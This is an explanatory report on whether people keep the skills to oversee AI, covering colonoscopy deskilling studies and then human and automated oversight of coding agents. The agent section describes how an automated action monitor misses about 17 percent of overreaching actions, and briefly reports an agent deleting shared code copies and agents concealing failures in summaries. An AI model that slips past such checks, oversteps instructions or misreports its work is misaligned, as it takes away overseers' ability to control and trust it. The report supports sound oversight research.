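Relying on AI may wear away the skills that oversight needs, but the evidence from studies of AI is limited and mixed. After four Polish clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before. A later Norwegian trial found no lasting change once doctors stopped using AI. Neither study measured how well the doctors caught the AI's errors. Unaided skill matters most when work must continue after a system fails, and when someone has to judge whether the system is still accurate.

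### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about people who supervise automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator must then do the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails.

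Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

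Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practical exercises would leave operators with knowledge they barely understood and soon forgot. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but operators who have to respond to a sudden failure have no time to do this.

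Even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge called it an impossible task for an operator to monitor a machine that does the job better. The operator cannot repeat the machine's calculations fast enough to check them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the job because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the operator and the machine disagree.

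She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most investment in training. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills gained through years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills.

"Impossible" is too strong for many AI systems. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as with the maze routes that ran through a wall. An overseer may also know something the system doesn't, like the social worker who had heard that the children now lived with their grandmother. Some AI tools also take away little practice. A radiologist who reads every scan with AI markings still reads scans. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and drafts none. Bainbridge's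 argument applies more fully to the lawyer than to the radiologist.

Even a moderate loss of skill could make an overseer harmful. Overseer A in the seeded-error example barely helped, reducing an AI's errors from 50 to 48 per 1,000 outputs. If lack of practice lowered A's detection rate from 80 to 60 percent and nothing else changed, the outputs would contain 58 errors per 1,000, more than if nobody had reviewed them.

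### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for such a loss because doctors already have a standard measure of their performance. In this examination, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools help by marking possible growths on the live video. The standard measure, called the adenoma detection rate, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It does not measure how often doctors catch an AI's errors.

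In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before installation. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

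| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the centres had AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. None of the other measures changed significantly. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, although these are too rare for the study to rule out a change.

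### Did the AI cause the fall?

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Patients in the later period were somewhat younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

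The results with AI also suggest that something else had changed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies with AI (186 of 734). They had found them in 28.4 percent without AI in the earlier period, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had lost more skill or attention than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would explain the lower rates both with and without AI.

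Workload is another possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, a set of comments for journalists, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might be more tired or take less time. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, and at least some of the increase filled time that the screening programme had freed, so the doctors may not have been much busier. Inspection times would help to settle this, but the study had no record of them.

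Chance may have exaggerated the fall at some centres. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, dropping about 12 points at the one that started at 39.7 percent. An unusually high rate is often partly luck and tends to drop next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this effect could explain the large falls at these two centres. It is less likely to explain why the rate fell at all four.

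Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. If AI did affect them, this seems the more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's markings may search less actively when it is off, yet still be able to search well.

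The researchers who conducted the study describe it as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials in their reply to a letter about it, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), which was printed with the reply. Sánchez likewise classes the finding as a signal from a single study.

### What later studies found

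*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Inexperienced doctors had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and experienced doctors more than 1,000. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

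| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. If the experienced doctors' rate had fallen by 6 points, as it did in Poland, the trial would have had about a 90 percent chance of detecting it. The chance was only about 60 percent for the inexperienced doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last phase. (Both figures are the author's estimates and treat each colonoscopy as independent.)

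The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a change of habit better than a real loss of skill.

The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance, however. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much, in which case removing it would have little effect on their performance. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average about 17 months later than those in the first. Normal progress over that time could have hidden some harm from AI. The trial also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones.

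A three-year study in Japan found no decline either. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who started with high adenoma detection rates kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, while the rates of those who started low did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

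All of these studies measured how well doctors work without AI, which is the skill they need for handover. To detect errors, doctors must notice growths that the AI misses while it is marking other things. They could do well on days without AI and still search carelessly on days with it. To find out whether error detection declines, researchers would have to count the growths that the AI missed and the doctor found, both soon after the AI arrived and a year or more later.

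### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors had decades of practice before they started using the AI. A trainee who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge had this worry about later generations.

A department can become worse at oversight even if nobody in it loses any skill. Suppose a department has 20 radiologists who trained before AI arrived and who catch 80 percent of the AI's errors. Two retire each year, and their replacements, who trained with AI, catch 60 percent. After five years, the department's average has fallen to 70 percent. A hospital that compared each radiologist only with their own past results would miss this decline.

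To detect this problem, researchers need to compare people who learn with AI to similar people who learn without it, preferably assigned at random. Anthropic, the AI company, published a randomised study of programmers learning with AI help in early 2026. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at colonoscopies done independently by six endoscopists, some of whom had trained with AI and some without. It reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. With so few people and no random assignment, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

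AI could plausibly help some learners and harm others, depending on how much of the task they still do. An AI that marks growths during a colonoscopy works somewhat like a teacher pointing at the screen. The trainee still has to steer the instrument and look at the growth, and sees an example they might have missed. But a tool that writes a whole program or contract can leave the learner with nothing to do but accept it.

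Good results with AI don't prove that doctors have learned, though. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors' improvement to last after the AI was removed. In the raw figures, the inexperienced doctors kept part of their gain, but the difference from their starting point was not significant and almost disappeared in the statistical model.

Using AI can also hide missing skills until the AI is gone. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) describe an accounting firm where staff discovered which skills they had lost only after the firm withdrew the software that had been doing the work. Similarly, an overseer might approve outputs for years without anyone noticing that the overseer could no longer recognise a bad one.

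### What aviation and air defence suggest

Aviation has dealt with this problem for much longer. In their reply to the letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research showing that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. The crash of Air France Flight 447 showed how dangerous a crew's poor preparation for flying by hand can be. The World Economic Forum article notes that pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and argues that people in other jobs should also be required to practise without AI, rather than left to do so on their own initiative.

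The comparison with pilots supports the idea that relying on automation wears away skills, but it is little help in estimating how much the skills of AI overseers would fade. Flying by hand uses fine motor skills, which may fade at a different rate from the ability to read a scan or judge a contract. A pilot may also have to take over within seconds, while many overseers of AI can pause, look something up or ask a colleague.

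The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, is closer to AI oversight because its crew must decide whether to trust the system's identification of a target. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the US Army, argued that the military had wrongly assumed that automation reduced the training crews need. Automation took over much of the routine work, but crews still had to recognise the rare cases in which the system misidentified an aircraft. That takes a deeper understanding of the system and the airspace than routine operation does.

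These incidents can't show how far better training would have helped, since the system itself had misidentified the aircraft. But they illustrate a mistake any organisation could make with AI, which is to cut the training budget in proportion when a tool takes over most of a job, even though the part left to people is the hardest.

### Remedies and what they cost

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the word "deskilling" is too alarming. They prefer "skill reallocation", because when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel lining and to decide what to do about each growth. The researchers think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is unavailable,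 working poorly or misleading.

That is a useful way to decide which skills to protect, but the Polish study doesn't support the letter's claim that reallocation is happening, because it did not measure whether doctors had become better at anything else. The letter's main practical proposals are regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how people perform with and without it.

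The most obvious remedy is regular work without AI. In 1983, Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some people may welcome this, since she knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

The Polish study gives reason to doubt that regular practice without AI preserves doctors' skills. After the AI arrived, doctors still did 47 percent of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, working without it almost half the time was not enough to prevent the fall. If AI didn't cause it, the study provides no evidence of a problem that needs this remedy. Practice without AI might still work better in longer blocks, which would give people time to return to their old habits, or with feedback on what they missed. None of the colonoscopy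 studies tested either approach.

Practising without AI may also harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it. If they did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would find a polyp in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so practising without it would not have measurably harmed their patients, but inexperienced doctors probably need the practice more.

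When the evidence is a stored image, radiologists can practice without the AI and the patient can still benefit from it. They can read some scans and record their findings before they see the AI's output, and the hospital pays only for the extra time. This workflow did not help doctors catch the failing AI's errors in the heart-sound experiment, but it might still preserve the skill of reading a scan, which that experiment did not test.

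Training on a simulator puts no patient at risk. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach how a process generally behaves, and that still pictures were enough for some kinds of fault. Training for faults that develop over time requires a moving simulation, and training for fast, accurate reactions requires a highly realistic one. So an airline needs expensive equipment, while a hospital could start with an archive of old scans whose correct diagnoses are known. The archive would also give trainees feedback, which ordinary work often lacks, and the hospital can add staged AI failures to it.

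No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on those operators for the intelligence that the instructions lack.

Under a rotation scheme, some staff would work without AI for weeks or months and then swap with others. This keeps everyone in practice and ensures that the organisation always has people who can do the work unaided. It also requires enough staff to cover the slower work, and means that a share of the cases is handled without the AI's help. None of the colonoscopy studies tested rotation, though the Norwegian doctors' last phase resembles the stage when staff return to working without AI.

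Separate records would help an organisation decide whether it needs any of these remedies. But when findings are rare, individual records are almost useless for this. The author estimates that a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each before they had AI. A hospital would have to combine many doctors' results, or test each doctor on a set of recorded cases with more growths than usual.

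### If the system is safer alone

It might seem pointless to maintain a medical skill once a machine is better at it, just as accountants aren't expected to practise long division. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking each result. It detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the condition. A clinic that uses such a system doesn't need a specialist's skill for every patient, so specialists could treat people in the time they would otherwise spend keeping up their screening skills.

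Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire replied to this kind of argument in the Science Media Centre comments, saying that a cyberattack or computer failure could take the AI away and patients might then be worse off than before it arrived. That is true on the day of the failure, but short failures rarely outweigh a large benefit on all the other days. Suppose that, compared with before the AI arrived, doctors find growths in 5 more patients per 100 when it is working and 6 fewer per 100 when it is down. Patients would lose out overall only if the AI were down more than about 45 percent of the time.

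Losing manual skill matters more when the work cannot wait for the system to be restored. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies until the system is running again, but a crew cannot pause a flight. Bainbridge made a similar distinction. She thought that if stopping a process is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut it down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must also be automatic, because no person could understand the situation in time. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Manual skill is most valuable in the remaining cases, where the process must continue and a person has a few minutes to act.

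Whether a system seems safer also depends on what it is compared with. In Poland, colonoscopies with AI had a higher adenoma detection rate than those without it during the same months (25.3 against 22.4 percent), though the difference could be due to chance. But the rate with AI was lower than the same doctors' rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group have already come to depend on it. If they are right, a hospital that compares its doctors with and without AI today could conclude that the AI is indispensable when it has only made them worse at working without it. To avoid this mistake, the hospital would have to record how well they work before it introduces AI.

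A system that was safer when the hospital bought it may not stay that way, or may never have been as good as its maker believed. Sánchez cites a widely discussed type of failure, in which a deployed tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) performed poorly when researchers tested it on independent data. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Later events, such as a confirmed infection, show whether some tools were right, but checking others, including many that read images, requires someone who can judge the case without the AI.

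A hospital could therefore let most of its staff lose a skill if the system is safer working alone and the work can wait, but it would still need a few people who practise enough to check the system and teach others. Those people would be expensive, because they would spend much of their time doing work the machine could do. Their jobs would also be easy to cut, because nobody would notice a difference until the system went wrong.

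## Can people oversee AI agents that act at length on their own?

People can oversee AI agents to some extent, but approving every step is a poor way to do it. In a test by Anthropic, paid testers stopped only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands that a coding agent seemed to propose. Reviewing finished work may be more effective, though in one experiment people fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. Automated checks and limits set in advance leave people with less to review, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do and judge whether the result achieves it.

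### What changes with an agent

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. A coding agent, for example, reads a programmer's files, changes them, runs commands and tests the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but few users can have read everything as it appeared.

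Errors also build up over many steps. If each action independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a run of 100 actions has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. An overseer who catches 80 percent of errors as they happen reduces the chance that any get through to about 18 percent, but has to judge all 100 actions. An uncaught error can spoil later steps that depend on it. Some actions can't be undone, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work against them.

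Checking an agent's finished work may take as much skill as producing it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards. The developers found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

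### Code that passes the tests

That shortcut fails when the tests don't cover the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks, split into two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct piece of code, one that failed the automatic tests because of an error, and one that passed them despite a "silent" defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

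In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects.

| | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
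|---|---|---|
| Checked more than the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but they recognised and fixed more defects. Either feedback or practice may explain the improvement, and the two can't be separated because every group received feedback. Some participants also became suspicious, including one who said the results suggested "a trap in the questions". Suspicion helped here because two thirds of the tasks contained an error. The main results do not show how often participants broke correct code.

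Alertness seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This finding is tentative because the second group had only six people and the two counts add up to one fewer fixed defect than the overall result implies.

Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed the defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

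The tasks were short, and success rates varied with the defect, from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on the one with refunds. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how checking fails than of how often it would fail in a real software project.

### Learned supervision or growing complacency?

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless they switched on automatic approval. In its analysis of usage, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

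In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical, noting that these users "don't intervene much more often".

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better supervision. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so has less need to interrupt. Longer turns also give users more opportunities to interrupt. For example, if the interruption rate rose from 5 to 9 percent per turn while turns grew from five actions to 12, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Users most often stepped in to supply missing information or corrections (32 percent), but in 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

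Anthropic would need to know what happened when the agent was wrong to distinguish supervision from complacency. Experienced users who have learned to supervise should catch more of the agent's errors than new users do on similar tasks, without stopping more of its correct work. If experienced users have grown complacent, serious errors should get through more often. Researchers could plant errors in the sessions of new and experienced users who have automatic approval switched on, then measure how often each group catches the errors and how often it stops correct work.

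Anthropic has since run a test with seeded errors, but on permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers did a coding study without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The detection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

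The testers seem to have grown complacent within a single session, although people who click quickly also see more prompts, which could explain part of the fall. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, low stakes alone probably don't explain why testers caught so few of the clearly dangerous commands.

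Real users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly. If 99 percent of the commands are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve 99 percent. The test also doesn't show whether experienced users who have stopped using the prompts supervise well in other ways.

### Judging an AI that is usually right

Someone who uses a good agent knows that it is usually right, and this belief can affect how they check its work. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied it in *Confirmation bias* (2025), through two experiments on scalable oversight, which is research on how people can check AI systems more capable than themselves.

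In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 language model, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. It had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers before they began to question it.

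| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before questioning the model | 55% |
| People after questioning it, without the two arguments | 69% |
| People after questioning it, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Overall, people with the model answered 71 percent of questions correctly, significantly less than the model alone. The two arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. They helped people when the model was wrong, but people who read them also moved less towards the model's answer in general. A promised bonus for good questioning had no significant effect either.

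Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, a detection rate of 37.5 percent. By the author's calculation, they also rejected about 18 percent of the model's correct answers. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, and in another 12, good questioning contributed little or nothing. In the other 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in several ways, or both.

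All participants had received advice to ask for specific facts first, put each possible answer to the model in a fresh conversation, and ask for detailed reasoning. The best judges' results show that this can work, but those judges account for only about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong.

In the second experiment, participants judged long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. One of the two groups also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but did no better overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Similarly, users who look for evidence supporting an agent's work, or ask the agent how to verify it, may become more confident in work that is wrong.

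Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, at least on questions of fact.

### Does agent design weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make good oversight harder and also erode the abilities it requires. Agents produce long, fast-changing records of their plans and actions, and users get into the habit of approving them. The paper summarises the loss of ability as "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use agents.

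Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they offer no direct evidence that it is happening. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Agents will then produce more of these summaries, and users will find even less reason to look closely.

Anthropic's test supports the claim that people come to approve prompts out of habit. The claim about lost abilities has weaker support, because the evidence on deskilling is mixed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after a round of overseeing and feedback, so overseeing does not necessarily make people worse at it.

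Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents differ from search engines because a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues also agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not with fatigue or with a user who lacks the competence to judge the work, so they reject the objection that these would solve the problem.

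Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures, but did not test any of them. The table compares the main ones with the closest evidence.

| Proposed measure | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Have users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Tested with decision aids: helped lay people choose meals, but not doctors with a failing AI |
| Require explicit approval of consequential actions | Tested with an agent: testers approved most of the dangerous commands |
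| Let software check what needs no human judgement | Tested with an agent: an automated check stopped 89 percent of the same commands |
| Have users review related changes together | Partly tested: people fixed 39 percent of silent defects in finished code, with no comparison to step-by-step review |
| Seed errors to find overseers who need a break or retraining | Tested as a way to measure detection, but not to improve it |
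| Watch for falling review times | Indirect: people spent longer on the defects they fixed |
| Schedule breaks and rotate staff | Indirect: testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts |
| Track whether users ask for more evidence when stakes rise | None: a new proposal |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as users tire | None: a new proposal |

They also suggest asking users at important moments what evidence would change their minds, training them to notice their own fatigue, and not letting anyone who benefits from an approval serve as the overseer. They report no trials of these measures with agents.

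Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. Choosing what to monitor is also difficult. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed silent defects spent more of their time not typing than people who missed them, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed, cursor movement, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two groups. An employer who rewarded visible activity might therefore discourage careful review.

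### Alternatives to approving every step

Users could review only the decisions that matter most. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its permission prompts. Plans are easier to change because the agent hasn't done the work yet. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors, since users may reject many plans because they changed their minds. The agent may also carry out a good plan incorrectly.

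Some actions deserve a separate decision because nobody can reverse them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing the eight irreversible actions in 1,000 would take 16 minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours. But someone has to identify the eight in advance, and a reversible error can still do harm if nobody notices it.

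The agent can also stop and ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As with any handover, this helps only if the agent recognises that there is a problem.

Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone staying alert. A developer can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it cannot reach the network or other systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capabilities. But a tightly limited agent can do less, and users tend to loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 43 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had approved broad rules, such as letting it run any Python program, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. An organisation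 that relies on limits therefore has to decide who may change them.

AI can also help check agents' actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model reviews potentially harmful actions before they happen. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot sway it towards approval. The check blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 9 to 30 percent.

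Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the check would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed every blocked action would review 48 actions instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without review.

In the test with paid testers, the automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the check would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it still lets 11 percent through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review actions that make high-stakes changes to live systems.

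Evidence from real use also favours the check, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

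Finally, an organisation can practise systemic oversight by looking for patterns across many sessions. Anthropic logs incidents in which its agents went too far. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Anthropic used examples like this to adjust the automated check. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing agents' summaries with records of what they did, because agents sometimes conceal failures. Such reviews can prevent a mistake from recurring, but they don't protect the first user it harms.

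### What the person must still be able to judge

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions. The user may be the only one who knows what the instruction covers, so they have to spell that out and be able to recognise when an action goes beyond it.

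In the 400,000 sessions, users also made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, which set what the agent should achieve, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Anthropic found that users who knew more about the subject tended to get better results. Sessions ended in verified success 15 percent of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28 to 33 percent of the time when the user had at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, it still ended in verified success 4 percent of the time for novices and 15 percent of the time for experts.

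Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules an account-checking program must enforce. The accountant notices when the program mishandles a special case at the end of the month. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations succeeded almost as often as software professionals. This suggests that users can direct an agent without being able to do all its work themselves.

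A link between users' expertise and their success with an agent does not show that expert users can detect the agent's errors. An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same conversations, and one sign of expertise was how often the user corrected the agent. Passed tests could also count as evidence of success, but the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the tests. In that experiment, people with more programming skill fixed more of these defects.

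How much technical skill the overseer needs depends on where an error would show. An accountant who can't read code could still find the missing refunds by entering a charge and an equal refund. They would have to think of that case, know that the balance should be zero, and realise that the tests the program passed had not covered it. If the agent's program gave the right balance but left customers' data open to strangers, the accountant might never notice, and the organisation would need someone who could inspect the code.
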